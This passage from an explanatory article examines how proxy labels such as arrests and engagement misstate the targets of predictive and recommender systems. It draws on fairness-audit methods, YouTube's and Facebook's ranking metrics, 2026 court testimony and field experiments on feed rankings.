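
The distortion is worse if the department sends all ten patrols to the district with the higher prediction. Police then record 50 crimes a week in East and none in West. After ten weeks the records total 530 crimes in East and 20 in West, although the real figures are still equal.

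Patrols can become unequal even if the two districts start out equal. Suppose the records begin with one crime in each district. Every day a single patrol goes to a district chosen at random, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far, and records one more. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. East's share of the patrols eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Half the time, one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols, purely because of early luck.

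Data that do not depend on patrols can break the loop. Suppose that residents of each district report 25 further crimes a week, and the department again divides its patrols in proportion to the previous week's records. If s is East's share of patrols this week, its share next week is

s′ = (25 + 50s) / 100

If East starts with 60% of patrols, its share falls to 55%, then 52.5%, and approaches one half, but only because residents of the two districts report crime equally. In general, East's share of patrols approaches its share of residents' reports, so if people in one district trust the police less and seldom call them, the data will understate crime there. If the department instead sends all its patrols to the district with the higher count, East will keep recording 75 crimes a week and West 25, even with equal reporting.

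### Construct validity and fairness metrics

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal any of these faults, because the test cases carry the same kind of label as the training data. Jacobs and Wallach therefore proposed that computer scientists adopt social scientists' methods for judging a measure. The idea had some precedent in *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016), a set of lecture slides that listed construct validity under the choice of a label. American employers also knew of construct validity, since the federal guidelines on employee selection accept evidence of it when a test is meant to measure a trait such as honesty.

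Social scientists first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. Arrest records may be reliable, because two clerks who read the same file will usually agree on whether police made an arrest. It is harder to establish that a measure is valid, meaning that it measures the intended construct, so researchers look for several kinds of evidence. They check convergent validity by comparing the measure with others of the same construct. For example, they can compare arrests with surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts the outcomes that the construct should predict. It has discriminant validity if it does not track a different construct, such as how heavily police patrol a person's neighborhood.

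An ordinary fairness audit compares error rates or selection rates between groups and does not check for any of this. Suppose that a model in the arrest example above predicts every arrest perfectly, flagging 100 people in the first group and 50 in the second. Measured against arrests, it makes no errors in either group, so it passes every test that requires equal error rates. But it misses half of the actual offenders in the first group and three-quarters of those in the second. The health-cost algorithm had the same kind of defect, although it was fairly well calibrated on cost.

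Fawkes and colleagues describe a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews and uses it to screen job applicants. To rule out discrimination, the company checks standard fairness metrics on held-out data. But research has documented that performance reviews are often discriminatory, and metrics calculated from them are biased in the same way. According to Guerdan and colleagues, Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness itself as a construct that any formula captures imperfectly.

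### Checking a label when nobody can observe the target

If the target T were recorded, a developer could train on it and avoid the problem. A test for a bad label therefore has to work without T, which requires assuming something about how T relates to the data.

Guerdan and colleagues try to make these assumptions explicit by splitting the construction of a predictive tool into two steps. The developer first builds a measurement model, a rule for estimating T from recorded information such as past decisions and one or more proxies. The developer then trains a prediction model to forecast that estimate for new people. Developers can test the second step on held-out data, but they can't test the first this way because no record of T exists to compare the estimate with.

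Many developers skip the first step and so in effect assume that P equals T. Guerdan and colleagues list five methods that rest on this assumption, all proposed for combining human judgment with algorithms. Other methods rest on a different assumption. One uses past decisions where experts consistently agreed and the recorded outcome everywhere else, on the assumption that experts who agree are right. If the admissions staff at St George's agreed in rejecting women, this method would preserve their prejudice.

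The paper's main tool is a diagram of cause and effect. A developer draws arrows between the inputs, the past decisions, T and P to identify which problems can arise. For instance, if a decision cannot affect the outcome, as when a model estimates the calories in a photographed meal, mismeasurement is still possible but selective labels are not. The diagram's accuracy depends on how well the developer understands where the data came from. It shows only one round of decisions, so it does not cover the policing loop.

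Guerdan and colleagues recommend several ways to check a measurement model. One is to train a model on one proxy and test it on others. In child welfare, a model trained to predict placement in foster care could also be tested on hospitalizations. But agreement between proxies is reassuring only if their errors are unrelated. Rearrest and reconviction both depend on policing, so a model that predicts both may simply be predicting police attention. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare in which a developer asks what concerns would remain if the model predicted its label perfectly. The test takes little effort and needs no data, and the perfect arrest model described above would fail it.

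Sensitivity analysis puts a number on the doubt. Instead of assuming that P equals T, an auditor assumes that they differ for at most some fraction δ of people:

Pr(P ≠ T) ≤ δ

The auditor then computes the best and worst values that a fairness metric could take. Suppose that a model flags 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000, and that 60 of the flagged people in each group are later arrested. Measured by arrests, the model's precision is 60% for both groups. Suppose also that 2% of the 2,000 labels, or 40, are wrong. If all 40 belong to flagged people in one group who offended without being caught, the model's true precision is 100% for that group and 60% for the other, a gap of 40 percentage points that the arrest data would hide.

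Fawkes and colleagues automated this calculation for many metrics and kinds of bias. They judged that 69% of the realistic fairness benchmark datasets they examined had a proxy label in place of the true outcome. All of these datasets had at least one of three problems: a proxy label, selection bias, or an outcome affected by an organization's other policies. In one test on the Adult dataset, they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The worst-case violation of equalized odds, a common fairness metric, then reached its maximum possible value.

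These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall in exactly the most damaging places. An auditor can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but cannot confirm those from the data either. An earlier analysis of criminal records assumed that everyone recorded as reoffending really did, so the only errors were offenders who escaped detection. Fawkes and colleagues reproduced its results, then found that the bounds changed under the reverse assumption, that every offender is caught and the errors are false convictions. They advise auditors to begin with as few assumptions as possible and see which added ones most affect the result.

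The most robust metric in their experiments was demographic parity, which requires a model to select the same proportion of each group. It does not use the label, so errors in the label cannot affect it. The perfect arrest model would fail this test because it flags twice as many people in one group. But it would also fail if the two groups really did offend at different rates, so a failure does not show that the label is wrong.

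### A falsification test for forbidden predictions

Coston asks a narrower question: does a score predict something it should not, such as race, as well as it predicts what it should? The auditor names one or more permissible proxies P₁, P₂ and so on, and an impermissible one, Q. Write f for the score and ℓ for the loss function. The score has discriminant validity if

E[ℓ(Q, f)] > E[ℓ(Pⱼ, f)] for every permissible proxy Pⱼ

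To pass, the score must have a larger expected loss on the forbidden outcome, Q, than on each permissible proxy. The test starts from the hypothesis that this is false and passes the score only if the data contradict that hypothesis strongly enough. It first uses a fitted curve to convert the score into a separate probability for each outcome. If there are several permissible proxies, it then ranks the losses for each person and checks whether Q ranks worse than chance would explain. A failure is formally inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small. The test never uses T, but it assumes that the permissible proxies reflect T better than Q does.

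Coston applied the test to data on American law students. The model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second version, trained to remove information about race, also failed.

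The failure on race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of students in these data are white. Without any information about the student, always predicting a 93% probability of being white gives an average log loss of about 0.25. The equivalent guess for grades, which split the students in half, has a loss of 0.69, and the model predicted grades only somewhat better than that. The fitted curve lets any score do at least roughly as well as the uninformed guess, so a score with no information about race would also have failed. Coston's result for family income fits this explanation. The score barely predicted whether a student came from the top income bracket, but it failed that test too, with a lower loss on income than on grades for 92% of students, which is about the share of students outside the top bracket.

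A simpler statistic, the AUC, gives better evidence that the model tracked race. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with some characteristic scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, and it does not depend on how common the characteristic is. The AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50, or chance, for gender. So the model distinguished white from non-white students much better than it distinguished strong students from weak ones, although the dataset had lost some records, particularly of non-white applicants. The formal test might also separate the two explanations if each loss were compared with that of an uninformed guess for the same outcome.

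Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, with rearrest as the permissible proxy. The score failed when Q was being under 25, and narrowly failed when Q was race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. As Coston acknowledges, a pass would not have shown that the score measures crime. A score can predict rearrest better than it predicts race and still reflect any bias in who gets arrested.

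### When to drop the prediction

The hospital researchers could replace cost with a count of illnesses because the records contained both. A court has no comparable record of undetected crime, and an admissions office cannot look up how its rejected applicants would have done. Some researchers argue that organizations should stop trying to predict an outcome when no better label exists. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue against predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They examine eight cases and find recurring problems: the label rarely measures what people care about, the training data rarely match the setting where the model is used, and a good prediction may not lead to a good decision.

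The last of these objections would apply even if the label were perfect. A court that knew a defendant would miss a hearing would still have to decide whether to detain the defendant or send a reminder and a bus ticket. Coston likewise says that developers whose model fails the falsification test should reconsider whether the task is suitable for prediction, rather than adjust the model until it passes.

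The main counterargument is that an organization that drops an algorithm must still decide somehow. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing a predictive tool with the human judgment or fixed rules that would replace it. At St George's, the alternative was the staff whose decisions the program had copied. Fixed rules can be arbitrary too. For example, the priority categories that American agencies use for housing vouchers mix local ties, health needs and older ideas about which poor people deserve help.

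Such comparisons have produced mixed results. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising program that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out found little or no effect. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell sharply after the state adopted algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but Liu and colleagues caution that the effect of the assessment is hard to separate from the effects of other criminal justice reforms under way at the same time.

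A randomized trial can avoid part of the label problem, because it measures whether people graduated rather than whether the model predicted its label. This works well for graduation, which a university can count, but it would work less well for a tool meant to reduce crime if the trial had to measure crime by arrests.

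## How engagement came to stand for what users want

Courts and employers mismeasure their targets partly because they observe so little. Recommender systems have far more data. A video service can log every click, pause and return visit, but most viewers never tell it whether they were glad they watched. Companies filled the gap by assuming that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. If this assumption is right, engagement is a good proxy for user welfare, and a feed that maximizes engagement serves its users.

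### From predictions to a ranking

A feed typically ranks each post by a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will like it, comment on it and so on. Commercial versions are much more complex. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of Washington Post reporting, Facebook's system used more than 10,000 variables. An average post scored a few hundred points, but some scored a billion or more.

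Suppose a user could see either of two posts. One is a friend's account of recovering from surgery, which the user would be glad to have read. The other insults the party the user votes for, and the user would rather not have seen it. The weights in this invented example resemble the points Facebook used in 2018.

| Behavior | Weight | Friend's post | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 5% |
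| Emoji reaction | 5 | 6% | 8% |
| Comment | 30 | 2% | 6% |
| **Score** | | **1.30** | **2.25** |

The insulting post ranks first because the user is more likely to comment on it, if only to argue. If the company cuts the weight of a comment from 30 to 5, the friend's post scores 0.80 and the insulting post 0.75, so the order reverses. The two posts tie at a weight of 6.25. The predictions are the same under both weights, and they may be perfectly accurate. A better prediction model would not fix the ranking, because the score does not include the user's regret.

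### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In early 2012, YouTube chose which videos to suggest by how many clicks they received. YouTube's post *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) compared this to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while surfing channels. Ranking by clicks also encouraged creators to use misleading titles and thumbnails. YouTube therefore switched to watch time and began to favor videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next.

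Views fell by almost 20% in a day, according to Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, in Businessworld's interview *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on why views are a bad metric*. Watch time rose. YouTube explained its reasoning in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, published that September: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". In the same paragraph, it mentioned that longer viewing creates more opportunities for revenue. YouTube expected one metric to serve both viewers and income, so the statement does not show which mattered more.

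Watch time was a better proxy than clicks in at least one respect, because it gave little credit to videos that users opened and quickly left. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Goodrow describes a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on several promising videos, finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match, and leaves each one after a few seconds. However, Goodrow also admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language, and watch time counts those hours as a success.

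By 2021, YouTube was also asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five. Few people fill out surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and tested it on answers held back from training. These ratings are much closer to user welfare than clicks are, but they come only from people who chose to answer. This is the selective labels problem again, and it means the test cannot show whether the model is right about people who ignore surveys.

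A high rating is not enough reason for YouTube to recommend a video, either. Goodrow notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but says the company demotes such videos anyway. Demoting videos does not always reduce engagement. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

YouTube has not published how much weight it gives surveys relative to behavior. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, the director, Beaupré, says that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value" and describes the objective as long-term value to the user. YouTube judges that value partly by whether people return, which is itself a behavior.

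### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to improve its proxy by choosing different behaviors to measure. In 2017 it began to count an emoji reaction as five likes, according to internal documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). One employee warned that this could favor controversial posts over agreeable ones. The headline is somewhat misleading, because the extra weight applied to every emoji. A Cato Institute blog post points out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Still, while the weights were equal, 100 "angry" reactions helped a post as much as 100 "love" reactions.

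In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would now promote "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) give the best account of what followed in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. According to the documents, the company had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. To measure success, the company gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether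 the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

As Zuckerberg had predicted, people spent less time on the platform. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But Facebook surveyed its users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt their feeds had become worse. Company researchers also found that publishers and political parties were changing what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

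This is an example of Goodhart's law. Comments may have been a fair sign of a meaningful exchange before 2018, but they became a worse one once publishers and political parties had a reason to provoke them.

Some of these sources are stronger than others. Facebook's surveys and memos show that its own staff saw the proxy diverge from its target. The parties and publishers had an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed, for example, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading most, but it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in fall 2017, but the clashes themselves could explain much of the increase. A Facebook spokesman said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed.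 Researchers have since run field experiments on feeds, which can separate the effect of a ranking from other causes.

Facebook's data scientists proposed fixes, including dropping a bonus for posts that the system expected to draw comments or shares far down a chain of reshares. Early tests reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed the bonus for civic and health information. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on likely comments and shares for political posts.

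### What came out in court

In February 2026, both companies had to explain their engagement targets to a jury in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentage points, according to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* (2026), a Reuters report. Another document described a goal to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13, as reported in WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*.

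Zuckerberg testified that Meta had once set goals for time spent but later dropped them and focused on "utility and value". Lanier also produced later "milestones" that projected daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these reflected an effort to maximize scrolling, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, and described a "basic assumption" that people will do something more if it is valuable to them. Lanier asked whether doing something more could also reflect addiction. Zuckerberg agreed that it could, but did not think that applied here.

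In 2013 YouTube set a more explicit target of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, which it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*). Goodrow, a YouTube executive, defended the goal as a measure of value to users. In testimony quoted by Dawn (2026), he denied that the company had designed YouTube to maximize time spent.

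In March the jury found both companies negligent. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports a $6 million verdict. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Several states also sued Meta in federal court in Oakland. That second trial ended in August with a $17 billion settlement before Zuckerberg could testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

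The Los Angeles trial put on record that both companies had set numerical targets for viewing time, which neither executive denied. It did not determine how well viewing time tracks user welfare, because the jury decided whether the companies were liable for harm to one person, and a settlement involves no findings of fact.

### Early objections to revealed preference

Critics had been attacking this assumption for more than a decade by the time Zuckerberg described it in court. In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a product manager at Google, circulated a slide deck urging colleagues to respect users' attention. In a 2016 essay, after leaving the company, he compared phones to slot machines, whose unpredictable rewards keep people pulling the lever. He mainly blamed competition for attention, which pushes companies to exploit psychological weaknesses. The companies later began using his campaign's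 slogan, "time well spent", themselves. In a 2021 post, Goodrow wrote that conspiracy videos and similar content do not meet the bar of "time well spent on YouTube" for most people.

The recommender researchers Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen argued in *Behaviorism Is Not Enough* (2016) that their field relied almost entirely on what users did to build and evaluate systems, and should also listen to what users said. For example, someone who wants to eat better may keep clicking on cake recipes. A system that learns only from clicks will recommend more cake, even though it could help the person eat better if it asked what they wanted.

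Neither objection shows how much engagement differs from what users want, or when. People often do more of what they enjoy, so engagement must sometimes be a good guide to what they want.

### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to work out when engagement reflects what users want. The platform in their model cares only about its users' welfare, so none of the harm comes from greed. But the platform observes only users' behavior, and it assumes that their choices reveal their preferences ("revealed preference").

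In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self views items one at a time. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, the user continues to the next item without thinking. They call p "moreishness", the quality that makes people keep eating potato chips. When an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gains an average of v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. Viewing an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

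A session then has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. Adding the phases gives

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Engagement here is the expected number of items in a session. The reflective self can anticipate all this, and if the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't visit.

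For instance, let W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow longer while the user gets less out of them, until the user abruptly quits. Engagement peaks at 15 items, when p is 10/11 and the user's utility is zero.

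The platform could also have lengthened sessions by making content that stays interesting for longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 8/9, the user again watches nine items, but utility rises to 18. A platform that sees sessions grow from five items to nine therefore cannot tell whether utility has risen from 10 to 18 or fallen from 10 to 6. More data on session lengths would not help, for the same reason that more arrest records do not reveal undetected crime.

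Moreish content is not always bad for the user, because something that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + 0.8p. Utility rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to 4.6 at p = 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only over the first part of this range.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the highest engagement is worse for users than the best available content, it is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer but gives less value per item, or both. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This case can arise even if the user has no impulsive self.

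They also prove a reassuring result. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, then maximizing engagement costs users little. Suppose that p never exceeds α and that the value of every kind of content lies within β of some figure v₀. The loss in utility is then at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the length of a session with the best content for the user. With α and β both 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, that comes to about 1.3. So the assumption behind YouTube's 2012 statement could be nearly right for some kinds of video and badly wrong for others.

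A platform needs more than session lengths to find out which kind of content it has. It could survey some users after their sessions. In the model, if p is greater than q, users with the longest sessions are the least satisfied, and if q is greater than p, satisfaction eventually rises with session length. The platform could also count visitors, since longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest that people are staying away to protect themselves. Finally, it could insert reminders to take a break. Someone who still wants to watch will ignore them, but someone watching only on impulse may leave, so a sharp drop in viewing after reminders is a sign of moreish content.

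The model is purely theoretical and leaves out habit formation, changes in content during a session, and users' errors in estimating how much they will gain from a visit. It also assumes that the reflective self is always right. But people who feel they ought to watch fewer comedies and more documentaries would not necessarily be better off if a platform changed their recommendations to match.

### How much utility engagement can cost

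*The Fault in Our Recommendations* finds a gap between engagement and utility even when users have no impulsive self and always choose what they value most. The gap arises because a click shows only that the user preferred an item to the alternatives, not by how much.

On each visit, the platform in this model shows two items, and the user picks one or leaves. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user, and leaving is worth 0 on average. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share of users and −1 to the rest, for an average of 0 across all users. For example, if 1% of users are enthusiasts, niche items are worth 99 to them. Tastes also vary randomly around these values.

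If the platform shows two popular items, the user picks one of them 84% of the time. If it replaces one with a niche item, the rate for a typical user falls to 76%. When enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform maximizes engagement by never showing niche items, so it never discovers who would have loved them.

The paper's alternative policy starts by showing one item of each kind. It switches to popular items once a user's choices suggest they are less likely than average to be an enthusiast. When enthusiasts are very rare, one visit is usually enough to prompt the switch, since a typical user passes over the niche item 91% of the time and an enthusiast almost never does. For a platform that values each visit 1% less than the one before, this policy reduces engagement by only 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. For a platform that values only the current visit, it would reduce engagement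 by 10.6% and raise utility by 29.3%.

These figures are not an estimate of what users lose on any real platform. The whole gain goes to the enthusiasts, and everyone else is slightly worse off during the trial. The gain is so large because the model is built so that the rarer enthusiasts are, the more they love niche items. The paper also reports simulations with smoother distributions of taste and a simpler policy that does not require knowing the distribution in advance. In these, too, utility rose a lot and engagement fell very little when high values were rare. A company might therefore be able to help its users while losing almost no engagement, but it would still reject the change if it judged the experiment only on engagement.

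### Bad incentives and bad inference

Critics of engagement-based feeds make two diagnoses. One is that the company profits from attention, so it maximizes engagement even when this is bad for users. The other is that the company wants to serve its users but misreads their behavior. Fines or a different business model could improve the company's incentives but would not help it learn what users value. It could learn this from surveys, but it would still have to act on the answers. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in designed without regard to profit would make the same error of inference if it reordered a feed by the user's past activity.

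Zuckerberg's testimony fits bad inference, at least if taken at face value. He denied that more time on Meta's apps is always better for the business, and asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. In the two-selves model, continued use shows only that a visit is better than staying away. In the table above, a user with p = 0.9 still visits because a session is worth slightly more than staying away, but has lost 90% of the benefit available at p = 0.

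The evidence for bad incentives comes mainly from decisions companies made after their own staff had pointed out a problem. In 2020, for example, Facebook refused to extend a fix that might reduce MSI. At the Oakland trial, a former Meta data scientist testified that the company had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its core metrics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). If the reminder would have cut viewing substantially, the two-selves model suggests that many teenagers were watching on impulse. The expected loss of engagement would then have been a reason to turn it on by default. Arturo Béjar, another former employee, testified that Meta's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*).

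Even these decisions do not completely rule out bad inference, because an executive who believed that comments and viewing time measure value would also have refused to give them up. Companies have sometimes accepted losses on a metric, as YouTube did with views in 2012 and Facebook did with viewing time in 2018, but both expected to gain on other measures of engagement. The two problems also reinforce each other. If a company assumes that longer viewing means happier viewers, its revenue never appears to conflict with their welfare, so it has little reason to measure welfare separately.

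The diagnosis also matters because, under the 2019 definition, such a feed is outer misaligned if the cause is bad inference but not if it is bad incentives. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even if profit is a large part of the problem, regulators need a model of user behavior to decide which practices to restrict. A rule against autoplay, for instance, would do more for people watching celebrity gossip on impulse than for people working through a course of science lectures.

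## Experiments on the gap between engagement and user welfare

The two-selves model explains how engagement and user welfare could diverge. Finding out how far they diverge on a real platform requires a measure of welfare that does not come from clicks or viewing time. Most large experiments on feeds lack one because they were designed to test whether algorithms divide people politically. In a few, researchers asked people whether they valued what they saw, enjoyed the platform or felt better, and the results conflict.

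### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final version in PNAS Nexus, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected with the tweets that users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated their combined set of about twenty tweets in random order, reporting how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. The answer to the second question is closer to a considered judgment than a click is, though it does not fully measure welfare.

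Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). For scale, a gain of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. Among political tweets, the ranked ones scored 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Time spent was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

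The ranking also favored emotional tweets. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility toward the opposing party or the reader's own, and left readers feeling worse about the opposing party by 0.17 SD. However, readers felt happier after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.12 SD.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. Twitter's ranking had already influenced which accounts people followed and perhaps what authors wrote, so the chronological feed was not a neutral baseline, and the audit could understate the ranking's long-term effects.

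### Attitudes and use on Facebook, Instagram and X

In 2023, academics working with Meta published experiments run on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The academics took no payment and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. The experiments measured what people saw, how much they used the platforms and what they thought about politics, but not whether a different feed made them better off.

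*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) moved users to a chronological feed for three months. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in a related experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Removing them also reduced users' knowledge of the news and had no significant effect on polarization.

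*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied the "echo chamber" in an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. The experiment reduced the share of content they saw from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but not the effects on polarization of around 0.03 SD that later experiments found.

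A chronological feed is a poor test of engagement ranking alone because Facebook's algorithm also demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, which is why untrustworthy content increased without it. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* objects that chronological order does not penalize accounts that post constantly. It also counts the drop in time spent against chronological feeds, but that assumes people were better off spending more time, which is the point in dispute.

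Experiments that turn an algorithm off may also miss the effects of having turned it on. In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among users who switched to the algorithm, engagement rose by 0.14 SD, and views on policy and current events moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Users who switched away from it showed no comparable change in their views. One explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

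This study did measure life satisfaction, and it found no significant effect on well-being in either direction, even though the algorithm raised engagement among new users. This is only weak evidence against treating extra engagement as extra welfare, because answers to a broad question about someone's life may not reflect a modest improvement in one app.

### Changing the ranking

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to rerank its feed, because a browser extension can rearrange posts before the user sees them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) used one on X in July and August 2024 to raise or lower people's exposure to posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the 1,256 participants felt less negative about the opposing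 party when they saw fewer such posts, and more negative when they saw more. The main outcome was again an attitude, and it changed by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of outcomes. They tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants kept the usual ranking or got one of the new ones, which promoted constructive posts, posts that both parties' supporters might value, or news from credible outlets. Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it grows on average in two and a half years in the United States.

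Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. If X's own ranking had maximized time spent, a change made for other reasons should not have increased that time. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so some of the extra minutes may have shifted from people's phones.

The study's title describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", but users' reports of their recent experiences on social media became slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The study found no effect on well-being. The decline came mainly from two rankings: one that added news and one that replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. Both removed or displaced posts that users may have valued. If the decline extended to users on X, they spent more time on the platform while having worse experiences.

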